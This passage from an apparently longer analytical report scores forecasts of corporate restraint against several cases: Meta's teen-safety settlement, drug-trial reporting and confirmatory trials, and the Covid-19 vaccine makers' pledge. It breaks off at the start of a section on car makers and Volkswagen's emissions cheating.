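Meta owes about $5 billion of the payment only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under similar time limits and age checks, and if the most profitable of them also owe the states comparable sums. Meta's terms would then tighten. The night block would run from 10 pm to 7 am, and teenagers could spend at most an hour a day on each app. The combined limit for Facebook and Instagram would stay at two hours.

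Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, even though it would save $5 billion if its rivals refused. In its announcement, Meta (2026) argued that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". Public appeals take little effort, but Meta also negotiated a clause that entitles it to easier terms if a state later gives a rival a better deal. Meta most likely fears losing teenagers to competitors more than the extra payment, which would be about $500 million a year. This supports Harris's argument that competition for attention puts a platform at a disadvantage if it restrains itself alone.

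Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. A month after Meta settled, TikTok made a similar agreement with Alabama alone (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). TikTok pays Alabama $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company. In late November, researchers were still saying that Meta's deal would work only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat signed on (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*).

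### What changed Meta's conduct

Law and litigation seem to explain Meta's safety changes for young users better than other incentives do. In *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former deputy information commissioner in Britain, compared the dates of platforms' announcements with those of new laws. He counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 42 came in 2021, compared with about 17 a year if they had been spread evenly. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which requires high privacy settings by default for children, took full effect in September 2021. Fines under the data protection law behind the code can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, which would be about $3.4 billion based on Facebook's 2020 revenue.

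Instagram made younger teenagers' accounts private five weeks before the code's deadline and seven weeks before the Journal published Haugen's documents, so her disclosures cannot have caused the change. Wood's count is limited evidence because it treats a new help page and a new default setting as one change each, and because other pressures also grew in 2021. That May, for example, 44 attorneys general asked Facebook to abandon a planned Instagram for children under 13. Still, the pursuit of growth can hardly explain the private accounts, since Meta reportedly expected to lose users by introducing them.

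Later changes also tended to come when legislators were paying attention. Instagram launched "Take a Break" in December 2021, the day before Mosseri testified to the Senate, and announced Teen Accounts in September 2024, the day before a House committee considered a child safety bill. Meta may have timed the publicity for work it had already finished, so the dates alone don't show that legislators caused the changes.

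Where the two-hour limit applies is a better test of why Meta adopted it. ABC News reports that the new safeguards will apply only in the United States, and the settlement binds Meta only in the states and territories that joined. Meta could have introduced the limit everywhere if it thought the limit was right for teenagers. Australia has banned children under 16 from holding social media accounts, and by August 2026 Meta had removed access from 756,000 accounts there. Meta does extend some protections without a legal requirement, such as the stricter content settings it introduced for teenagers worldwide in June 2026, but these probably reduce use much less than a daily limit does.

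James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, attributes the settlement to the growing number of lawsuits, the losses in New Mexico and Los Angeles, and parents' anger (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*). James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media also credits evidence from the trial and pending legislation in California (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Both explanations were made in hindsight, as is any calculation of what Meta feared. In a court filing, Meta put the possible penalties at up to $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely or impossible. Even a 1 percent chance of such a penalty would have an expected cost of $14 billion, more than the $12.2 billion that Meta has guaranteed to pay. At half a percent, the expected cost would be only $7 billion. Nobody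 outside the company knows what probability Meta's lawyers used, if they used one at all.

Reputation seems to have mattered less, at least with advertisers. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott over hate speech in July 2020, and Facebook's revenue still rose by 22 percent that quarter. Revenue was $118 billion in 2021, the year of Haugen's disclosures, and $201 billion in 2025. The guaranteed settlement payments come to about 0.6 percent of the 2025 figure each year, so the time limit may well cost Meta more than the payments.

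If the plaintiffs' claims about private accounts are accurate, staff had little success arguing inside the company. They had more after they left. Haugen's documents prompted the press reports that led to the states' investigation, and Béjar was the first witness at the trial. A forecaster who counted only the risk of resignations would have missed this effect, because the main damage came from evidence former employees gave regulators and courts.

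Zuckerberg's own values could have affected Meta's conduct, since he controls a majority of the shareholder votes and investors can't dismiss him. He used that freedom in 2018, when he accepted a fall in the share price. In the disputes over reshares and cosmetic filters, he reportedly used it to overrule his own safety staff. The selection argument and shareholder pressure matter less when a founder has this much control, but a forecaster can't infer from that control how the founder will decide.

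### YouTube and Pinterest

Companies with the same advertising business model have behaved differently, so advertising revenue does not determine everything. Though no law required it, YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, such as those making false claims about miracle cures. That December it reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

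The sacrifice was probably small, however. YouTube said the change affected fewer than 1 percent of its videos. Cristos Goodrow, who ran its recommendation system, wrote in 2021 that an earlier decision to demote sensational videos had increased viewing by half a percent within two and a half months. If the company's figures are right, the case hardly tests the critics' forecast, which concerns measures that require a noticeable sacrifice.

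YouTube also had a stronger commercial reason to act. Large brands had suspended their advertising in 2017 after finding it next to extremist videos, and YouTube depends more on such brands than Facebook does, because Facebook has millions of small advertisers. But YouTube was not consistently more careful than Meta. Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that YouTube's executives had ignored years of staff warnings about toxic videos, and the Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent.

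In 2023 the image-sharing platform Pinterest made all accounts of users under 16 private, with no option to make them public, whereas Instagram let users under 16 change the setting until September 2024. In 2025 Pinterest began prompting American and Canadian teenagers to close the app during school hours. Bill Ready, its chief executive since 2022, has argued that a platform can succeed without maximising the time people spend on it.

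Meta and Pinterest responded differently to the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017 after viewing material about self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. At the inquest in September 2022, a Pinterest executive admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it. Meta's representative said that most of the Instagram posts shown to the court were safe for children.

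Ready's values may explain part of the difference, but incentives can too. People can enjoy Pinterest without any contact with other users, so it lost little by making accounts private. Instagram depends on people finding and following each other, which is why Meta's growth team expected such a large loss. Pinterest was also under pressure, because NBC News had reported in March 2023 that men were using it to collect pictures of young girls, and two senators had demanded an explanation. A company that gave up as many users as Meta expected to lose, without a scandal or a new law, would be a better test of values, but neither YouTube nor Pinterest did that.

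### Verdicts

The narrow verdicts apply the critics' forecast in its sharpened form, while the broad verdicts rest on reconstructed forecasts.

| Decision | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's video and ranking changes, 2017 to 2020 | Partly right | Unscorable |
| Private accounts for teenagers on Instagram, 2019 to 2024 | Partly right | Hit |
| Meta's scam advertising, 2024 to 2025 | Hit | Hit |
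| Meta's acceptance of the settlement, August 2026 | Miss | Hit |
| Meta's compliance with the settlement | Unscorable | Unscorable |
| YouTube's cut in borderline recommendations, 2019 | Unscorable | Partly right |
| Pinterest's private accounts, 2023 | Unscorable | Hit |

On private accounts, the narrow forecast was right about the delay but wrong about the change in 2021. Assuming that a company will do what it did last year produces the same record, so the delay alone is weak evidence for reasoning from incentives. The broad forecast did better than both because Britain had published its code, including the deadline, in January 2020. The broad forecast can't be scored on the ranking changes because nobody could have estimated in advance how much Facebook's reputation was worth. The verdict on YouTube is mixed because it acted almost two years after its advertisers left.

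The verdicts on scam advertising depend on Reuters' documents being representative, which Meta disputes. The narrow forecast missed the settlement only because it leaves out penalties. Overall, Harris and Tufekci were partly right. They correctly expected Meta to resist measures that would lose it users, even when its own staff recommended them. But Tufekci saw the business model as the core of the problem, and Meta has now agreed to limit teenagers' time while still making its money from advertising.

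## Drug companies and the trials they promised to report or finish

The evidence on Meta comes largely from leaks and lawsuits, so it covers the decisions that whistleblowers and lawyers chose to expose. Drug trials leave a more complete record. A company seeking approval for a drug in the United States must register the supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and later give it the results, good or bad. Researchers can therefore count how many unfavourable results companies kept from the public and how many trials they never finished.

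### Antidepressant trials in the journals

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with the FDA's files on the same drugs. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Companies had told the FDA in advance which measure they would use to judge whether each trial succeeded, so Turner and colleagues could see when an article used a more flattering one.

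| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Judging by the articles, 94 percent of the trials were positive, but the FDA considered only 51 percent positive. The articles also exaggerated the drugs' average effect by 32 percent.

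Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Rejection is a less convincing explanation for the 11 negative trials that were published as positive. Nine of the articles on those trials omitted the result on the original measure.

The problem later became less severe. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, companies published seven in line with the FDA's judgement, compared with 4 of 37 in a recount of the older group. They did so for every trial of the two newest drugs, but for none of the five negative trials of another, vilazodone.

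In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children, and the company agreed to post its results online. Leading medical journals announced that they would reject trials not registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73 percent within five months in 2005. Congress then made reporting a legal duty. Turner and colleagues think these policies played a major role in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway.

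### The duty to post results

Under the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, the sponsor of a covered trial must post its results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The law does not cover phase 1 drug trials (the first small tests in people) or studies that only observe patients, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

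Sponsors disputed which trials the law covered until a more detailed rule took effect in January 2017. The rule allowed fines of $10,000 a day, and leaders of the US National Institutes of Health predicted "rapid increases" in reporting, according to the University of Oxford (2020).

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 percent of them and nothing for 36 percent. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018. The FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but the researchers found no record that it had collected any.

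Drug companies posted 50 percent of their trial results on time, compared with 34 percent for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors, and 31 percent for the US government. A forecaster who considered only financial incentives would have expected companies to do worse, since a university loses no sales when a drug fails.

Studies of other groups of trials found the same pattern. The largest, *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* (Baronikova, Purvis and colleagues, 2019), covered 29,377 trials, though some of its authors worked for a drug company. *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site* (Lexchin, Dong and colleagues, 2024) covered trials of drugs already on sale. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Šaler, Viđak and Puljak, 2024) examined one class of diabetes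 and heart drugs, and *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* (Aldurdunji, 2026) counted completed trials with a Saudi site.

| Study | What it counted | Companies (%) | Non-commercial sponsors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVito and colleagues | Results posted on time, as US law requires | 50 | 34 |
| Baronikova and colleagues | Results in the registry or a journal | 74 | 46 |
| Lexchin and colleagues | Results in the registry | 55 | 14 |
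| Šaler and colleagues | Results in the registry | 46 | 11 |
| Aldurdunji | Results in the registry | 48 | 4 |

The wider gaps probably exaggerate the difference in conduct, because the law does not cover many university trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results, but US law required results for only four of them. DeVito and colleagues made a fairer comparison because they included only trials that the law covers.

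### Enforcement since 2020

The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. Five years later its public list still showed no fines, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists (*FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). In March 2026 the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers. It was seeking "voluntary compliance" (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

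The FDA found that 29.6 percent of eligible trials had no reported results (Clinical Leader, 2026, *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results*). That is lower than the 36 percent in 2019, although DeVito and colleagues had predicted that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines. But the two figures may not cover the same trials, because in 2020 a US court extended the reporting requirement to many older trials. Neither figure measures how many sponsors met the deadline. In Europe, sponsors post only 48 percent of results on time, and regulators are preparing to enforce the rules (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Key Finding*).

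### Why companies reported more than universities

Fines can't explain the gap between companies and universities. Both faced the same potential fines, and the FDA imposed none, so the expected penalty was close to zero for each.

A legal duty may matter even without fines. Šaler and colleagues found that sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered, but for only about a quarter of the others. Lexchin and colleagues found that companies were far more likely than other sponsors to post results in the registry, where the law can require it, but not significantly more likely to publish them in journals, where it does not. However, trials covered by the law also differ from others in ways that could affect reporting.

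Compliance departments are another likely cause. In the DeVito study, the most experienced sponsors posted 66 percent of results on time and the least experienced 21 percent. Companies also posted many results just before the deadline, as staff who track due dates would. But experience does not fully explain the companies' better record, because among sponsors with similar numbers of trials, and after other adjustments, companies still had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with other sponsors.

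The rest of the gap may come from companies' dependence on the FDA. A university may never need a drug approval, but a drug company needs them repeatedly and must certify with each application that it has met the registry's requirements. If a drug would sell for $1 billion a year, a one-month delay in approval costs about $83 million in sales, while a month of fines costs $300,000. Even a small risk that an annoyed regulator would delay approval could therefore outweigh the fine. This explanation is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact inference, and DeVito and colleagues found no public record of the FDA acting over missing results.

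Promises seem to have made less difference. Baronikova and colleagues found public commitments to disclosure on the websites of 26 of the 30 large companies that belonged to the main trade associations, and on none of the 20 outside them. Members disclosed 77 percent of their trials, while the five non-members with data disclosed 67 percent. With so few non-members, the difference could easily have other causes.

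However, once a trial was overdue, its results were more likely to stay missing if the sponsor was a company. A sponsor that misses the deadline by accident can soon correct the mistake, so a long delay may be deliberate. These studies did not record whether the missing results were unfavourable, so companies could still be posting good results and withholding bad ones.

### Reporting a trial and describing it honestly

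A company can post its results and still mislead doctors about them. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the registry with articles in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74 percent of large late-stage trials. Some discrepancies may be harmless, but others change the message. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* added 31 newer antidepressant trials to those Turner and colleagues studied in 2008. Fifteen of the combined trials appeared in journals with negative results, but the summaries of five of those articles still concluded that the drug worked.

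Counting reported trials would not reveal how badly Merck behaved over its painkiller Vioxx. In March 2000 Merck learned from a trial of about 8,000 patients that people taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Its research chief, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an internal email that the heart problems were "clearly there". Merck gave the results to the FDA and published the trial that November, but it told doctors that naproxen had probably protected the other patients' hearts. The published article left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, and Merck trained its sales staff to dodge questions about the risk. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003. In September 2004 another trial showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide without being ordered to.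 Its shares fell 27 percent that day, a loss of more than $25 billion. It later paid $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims and $950 million to settle the US government's case over its marketing.

### Trials that companies must finish after approval

Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence of benefit. For example, a cancer drug may qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

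A narrow forecaster expects the company to delay that trial once the drug is on sale. Suppose the drug earns $300 million a year in profit and has a one-in-three chance of failing the trial, which would end its sales. Each year of delay is then worth $100 million in expected profit and also postpones the cost of the trial.

In September 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 still had unfinished confirming trials. Of those 104, 35 had a trial past its original completion date, in the worst case by almost 12 years. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

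Those 35 cases were only 13 percent of all accelerated approvals, but the count leaves out trials that companies finished late. Academic audits followed drugs for longer. Naci and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2017 that, at least three years after approval, companies had completed half of 38 required studies. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approved uses of cancer drugs after more than five years. The FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22 percent, and 15 percent remained unresolved.

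Most companies eventually finish their trials, partly for reasons the simple calculation leaves out. A confirming trial often tests a cancer drug in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, so success opens a larger market. Delays can also have innocent causes. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

Companies have a stronger incentive to resist regulators when a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020. Covis, by then Makena's owner, contested the proposal, as Upjohn had done with Panalba, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

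### The FDA's new powers

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This timing matters because a company has more reason to recruit patients quickly while it is still waiting for permission to sell the drug. Congress also required companies to report their progress every six months and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

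The FDA has used these powers. In February 2024 it used the faster procedure for the first time, withdrawing its approval of the blood cancer drug Pepaxto three years after granting it. The maker, Oncopeptides, had agreed to withdraw Pepaxto after a disappointing confirming trial and then changed its mind. The next month the FDA refused to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab. Regeneron said the only obstacle was that recruitment for the confirming trials had not progressed far enough.

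It is too early to say whether companies now finish sooner. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reported that an analysis of FDA data found hundreds of follow-up studies behind schedule. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research in which companies had completed their follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten drugs. Both findings can be true, since a late study can still finish. But both cover follow-up studies in general, most of which are unrelated to accelerated approval.

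### Verdicts

DeVito and colleagues note that researchers had warned about unpublished trials since at least 1980. Those researchers were describing a general problem, so the forecasts scored here are reconstructed.

| Conduct | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing trials of older antidepressants, approved 1987 to 2004 | Hit | Hit |
| Publishing trials of newer antidepressants, approved 2008 to 2013 | Partly right | Partly right |
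| Companies' posting of results under US law, 2018 to 2026 | Partly right | Unscorable |
| Finishing confirming trials for drugs approved before 2022 | Partly right | Partly right |
| Finishing confirming trials under the 2022 law | Unscorable | Unscorable |
| Merck's marketing of Vioxx, 2000 to 2004 | Hit | Unscorable |
| Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx, 2004 | Miss | Hit |

Scoring both forecasts as correct for the older antidepressants assumes that companies, not journals, were mainly responsible for the missing trials. Before registries existed, outsiders could rarely detect a hidden trial, so taking penalties and reputation into account would not have changed the forecast. For the newer drugs, the narrow forecast failed to predict the improvement, while the broad forecast predicted more candour than companies showed.

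The narrow forecast was right that many companies would miss the deadline for posting results but wrong that they would do worse than universities. The broad forecast about posting depends on how much a company values the FDA's goodwill, which nobody could have estimated in advance. Both forecasts were right that companies would delay confirmatory trials, since the FDA rarely punished delays before 2022, but a forecaster who expected companies to leave those trials unfinished would usually have been wrong.

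The broad verdicts on Merck differ because the evidence changed. In 2000, an outsider could not have estimated how much concealing the heart risk would cost Merck. By September 2004, the new trial had made large lawsuits almost certain if Merck kept selling the drug.

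## The Covid-19 vaccine makers who agreed to wait for trial results

In 2020 the developers of Covid-19 vaccines could have tried to start selling before their main trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. The US president was asking for speed, and the potential revenue was large. In 2021 Pfizer took in about $37 billion from the vaccine it developed with the German company BioNTech, and Moderna took in about $18 billion from its own.

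The narrow forecast from a race model is that a company that could file early would do so, before a rival did. This forecast is reconstructed, although two University of Pennsylvania professors, Ezekiel Emanuel and Paul Offit, came close to making it in June 2020. *Could Trump Turn a Vaccine Into a Campaign Stunt?* (2020), their opinion article in The New York Times, imagined the White House pressing the FDA that October for an emergency use authorisation, which allows use before full approval. The only evidence would be that the vaccine produced antibodies. They expected drug companies "intensely competing for prestige and glory" to add to the pressure, but presented this as a plausible danger rather than a firm prediction.

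### The pledge and its gap

According to Dyer's *Covid-19*, a news report in the medical journal BMJ, FDA head Stephen Hahn said on 30 August that the agency might not wait for full results from phase 3, the large final trials. On 7 September, Donald Trump, who faced an election on 3 November, said that a vaccine might arrive "before a special date".

On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies, AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi, replied with a joint promise. The *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge*, published by Pfizer, committed them to submit vaccines to regulators only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy" in a phase 3 trial that met the regulators' requirements.

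*Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions* (Mezher, 2020) pointed out that the companies could still file before their trials had finished. In these trials, some volunteers receive the vaccine and others a placebo, and researchers wait for people to catch the disease. After a preset number of cases, an independent committee can examine the results early, in an interim analysis. A strong interim result might count as demonstrating efficacy. Pfizer and BioNTech hoped for such a result in October, six months before they expected to complete the main part of their trial.

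The cardiologist Eric Topol told Mezher that the companies should have promised to complete their trials as planned before filing. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School noted that they had not said what kind of phase 3 trial would qualify. They had also left the standard to regulators, so the pledge offered little protection if the FDA gave in to Trump.

The companies conceded little by pledging not to file on antibody levels alone. According to Emanuel and Offit, no vaccine since the 1950s had won approval without large placebo-controlled trials, so the companies were mostly promising to do what vaccine makers normally did.

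AstraZeneca, a signatory that was developing a vaccine with Oxford University, had already stopped vaccinating volunteers on 6 September after a British participant fell ill. The news broke on the day of the pledge. The British part of the trial restarted within a week, after an independent safety review (Baker (2020), in *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine is back on track after getting the green light*). The FDA did not allow the American part to resume until 23 October, according to Fortune's *AstraZeneca cleared by U.S. regulators to resume COVID vaccine trial* (2020).

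The pause is weak evidence that AstraZeneca put safety ahead of being first. The company called it routine, and the FDA decided how long the American delay would last. AstraZeneca had also promised to supply the vaccine at no profit during the pandemic, so it had less money to gain from being first.

### The FDA's two-month rule

The FDA closed much of the gap in October by asking for a median of two months' follow-up, so at least half the vaccinated volunteers had to be at least two months past their last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the FDA's senior vaccine officials, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks of vaccination. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data for a full licence. It still accepted that an interim analysis could support an emergency filing.

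The rule made authorisation before the election very unlikely, and White House officials blocked its publication for several weeks, according to a congressional investigation that Craven (2022) describes in *House report finds Trump officials sought to influence FDA during COVID pandemic*. On 6 October the FDA put the requirement into briefing papers for a public meeting without consulting the White House, then published the full guidance hours later. Roll Call reported that Trump called it a "political hit job".

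The guidance was not binding, and the FDA's vaccine chief, Peter Marks, said seven weeks would be acceptable (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*). But the agency could refuse to authorise a vaccine whose maker ignored the guidance, and it planned to have outside advisers discuss each application in public.

That same day Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, predicted that the companies would follow the guidance because public affirmation of the FDA's role mattered more to them than anything else (Mezher (2020), in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*). Gottlieb sat on Pfizer's board, so he probably knew more than an outsider would.

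The week before, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, had said the company would file on 25 November at the earliest, according to Fierce Pharma's *Moderna CEO says coronavirus vaccine won't be ready for FDA till late*. That date was two months after Moderna's 15,000th volunteer received a second dose. Bancel thought Pfizer's trial design might let Pfizer file sooner.

### Pfizer's untested swabs

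Pfizer had planned its first interim analysis after 32 cases, while several rivals intended to wait for about 50. To pass at that stage, the vaccine had to show at least 76.9 percent efficacy. With groups of equal size, that meant at most six of the 32 cases could be among vaccinated volunteers. Three weeks after signing the pledge, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, was still projecting a result in October, according to the journal Science.

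Ten days after the FDA published its guidance, *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla* gave a later date for filing. Bourla wrote that Pfizer might know by the end of October whether the vaccine worked, but would not apply until it had the safety data, in the third week of November. An early efficacy result could therefore no longer bring the filing forward.

The FDA had urged Pfizer to base its first analysis on more cases. Infections were also rising so quickly that the trial would probably reach 62 cases soon after 32, so the company asked to drop the analysis planned at 32. While it waited for an answer, it stored volunteers' nasal swabs without testing them. If it had confirmed 32 cases before the FDA agreed, the old plan would have required it to report the results.

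The FDA approved the change on 3 November, election day. By the time Pfizer had tested the stored swabs, it had 94 cases, which the independent committee reviewed on 8 November. The next day Pfizer and BioNTech announced that the vaccine was more than 90 percent effective. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November with the two months of follow-up the FDA had requested (RAPS's *Pfizer, Moderna COVID vaccines set for imminent EUA*), and Moderna applied ten days later. None of the nine companies sought authorisation before it had phase 3 results.

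Trump accused Pfizer of holding back the news until after the election, and the accusation resurfaced in 2025. GSK had told investigators that Philip Dormitzer, a vaccine scientist who had moved to GSK from Pfizer, said Pfizer's three most senior research executives were involved in a decision to deliberately slow testing until after the vote (House Judiciary Committee (2025)). Dormitzer called the allegation a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn't Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025), and Pfizer also denies it.

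If GSK's account is right, Pfizer gave up time against its competitors for political reasons, which would be weak evidence about its attitude to safety. But leaving the swabs untested does not seem to have delayed the filing, because Pfizer had to wait for the safety data anyway.

### Developers who did not sign

Some developers outside the pledge won government approval for their vaccines before finishing phase 3 trials. Russia approved Sputnik V, from the state-run Gamaleya Institute, in August 2020. According to Chemistry World's *Sputnik V to be approved without large human trial data*, the institute had apparently tested it on just 76 people and had not yet begun phase 3. China had approved emergency use of a vaccine from the company Sinovac in July. According to Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge To Safely Develop & Deploy A COVID-19*, nearly all of Sinovac's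 employees received it before phase 3 had finished.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the pledge, because the non-signers also faced different regulators and one of them, Gamaleya, was not a profit-seeking company. Gamaleya's case does show that a developer could get approval before phase 3 if its government wanted speed and its regulator agreed. A trade body for international drugmakers in Russia had asked the health ministry to wait, perhaps out of concern for safety, a wish to slow a competitor, or both.

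Despite its early approval, Sputnik V was 91.6 percent effective according to a trial report in The Lancet in February 2021, although outside scientists questioned the data. Yet in a poll that month by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 62 percent of Russians said they did not want it. The poll does not prove that haste reduced demand, because Russians had other reasons for distrust.

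### Why waiting made commercial sense

The narrow forecast was wrong because it left out public trust and the regulator. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that, in a survey of 10,093 American adults in the week of the pledge, 51 percent said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated, down from 72 percent in May. The survey also found that 78 percent worried more that approval would move too fast, and 20 percent that it would move too slowly.

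A drop of 21 percentage points represents about 54 million adults. The US government had agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 a dose, and at that price two doses for each of those adults would have brought the suppliers about $2.1 billion. One company's mistake could also have hurt the others. The FDA (2020) warned its advisers that trouble with Covid-19 vaccines might reduce confidence in vaccines in general, and several of the signatories sold many other vaccines. Each company therefore had a reason to want its rivals to wait too.

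Filing a few weeks earlier was worth little by comparison. Pfizer and BioNTech had already signed supply deals with governments and expected to have only 50 million doses in 2020 (Langreth, Kresge and Griffin, 2020, *Pfizer and BioNTech take the lead after study shows their vaccine prevents*). Those doses would bring in $975 million at the American price, and receiving that money three weeks earlier would be worth less than $3 million at 5 percent annual interest. Filing early might have won more orders, but Moderna's revenue shows that a company could do very well despite coming second.

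US law protected the makers of emergency vaccines from most injury claims, which reduced the risk of filing early more than the risk of waiting, so legal liability does not explain their caution. Health experts pointed out in the Lown Institute's *Trump's covid vaccine dilemma* that the companies still had a strong interest in showing that their vaccines worked.

The FDA's rule probably mattered more than the pledge. After signing the pledge, Pfizer still planned for an October result, and it named a November filing date only after the FDA published its guidance. The pledge may still have helped the agency resist the White House, since officials would have struggled to rush a vaccine whose maker would not apply for authorization.

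Some of the people in charge had reasons not to wait that came from their personal values. Ugur Sahin, BioNTech's co-founder and chief executive, had supported the 32-case analysis because "every day counts" in a pandemic. Covid-19 was killing around 1,000 Americans a day in early November, so delay would also lead to deaths.

| Decision | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The nine companies' refusal to file before phase 3 results | Miss | Hit |
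| AstraZeneca's trial pause | Unscorable | Hit |
| Pfizer's first interim analysis | Partly right | Hit |
| Pfizer and Moderna's wait for two months of safety data | Miss | Hit |

The narrow verdict on the interim analysis is mixed because Pfizer kept its plan for an early look at the data until an early look would no longer speed up the filing. The broad verdict on the two-month wait is based on Gottlieb's forecast, and the other broad verdicts are based on reconstructed forecasts.

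The broad forecast did no better than simply assuming that companies will keep their promises or act as they did before. The case is therefore stronger evidence against the narrow forecast than for the broad one. The companies also sacrificed little by waiting, so the case cannot show how they would have behaved if waiting had cost them billions.

### When rivals in a race hold back

Before expecting similar restraint in another race, including the one in which AI companies have called for a coordinated slowdown, a forecaster should check for these conditions, listed roughly in order of importance:

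- A regulator can keep the product off the market until it has seen the evidence, and is willing to resist political pressure.
- Customers can refuse the product, and they care about safety before anything has gone wrong. In 2020 the companies could see this in opinion polls.
- One company's failure would hurt its rivals' sales, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful.
- Second place still pays. Advance orders from several buyers helped to ensure this for vaccines, but a race in which the first company takes the whole market would make waiting much more expensive.
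- The delay is short and ends at a known point. Pfizer and Moderna could calculate almost to the day when they would have two months of data.
- Rivals can see whether anyone breaks ranks. A vaccine maker could not obtain emergency authorisation in secret.

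## Car makers: a braking promise and a cheated emissions test

A car maker can sometimes secretly depart from a shared standard, which a vaccine maker could not have done. On 11 September 2015, Volkswagen and nine other makers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on new cars in the United States. Seven days later, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Volkswagen kept the braking promise two years early.

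### A promise instead of a rule

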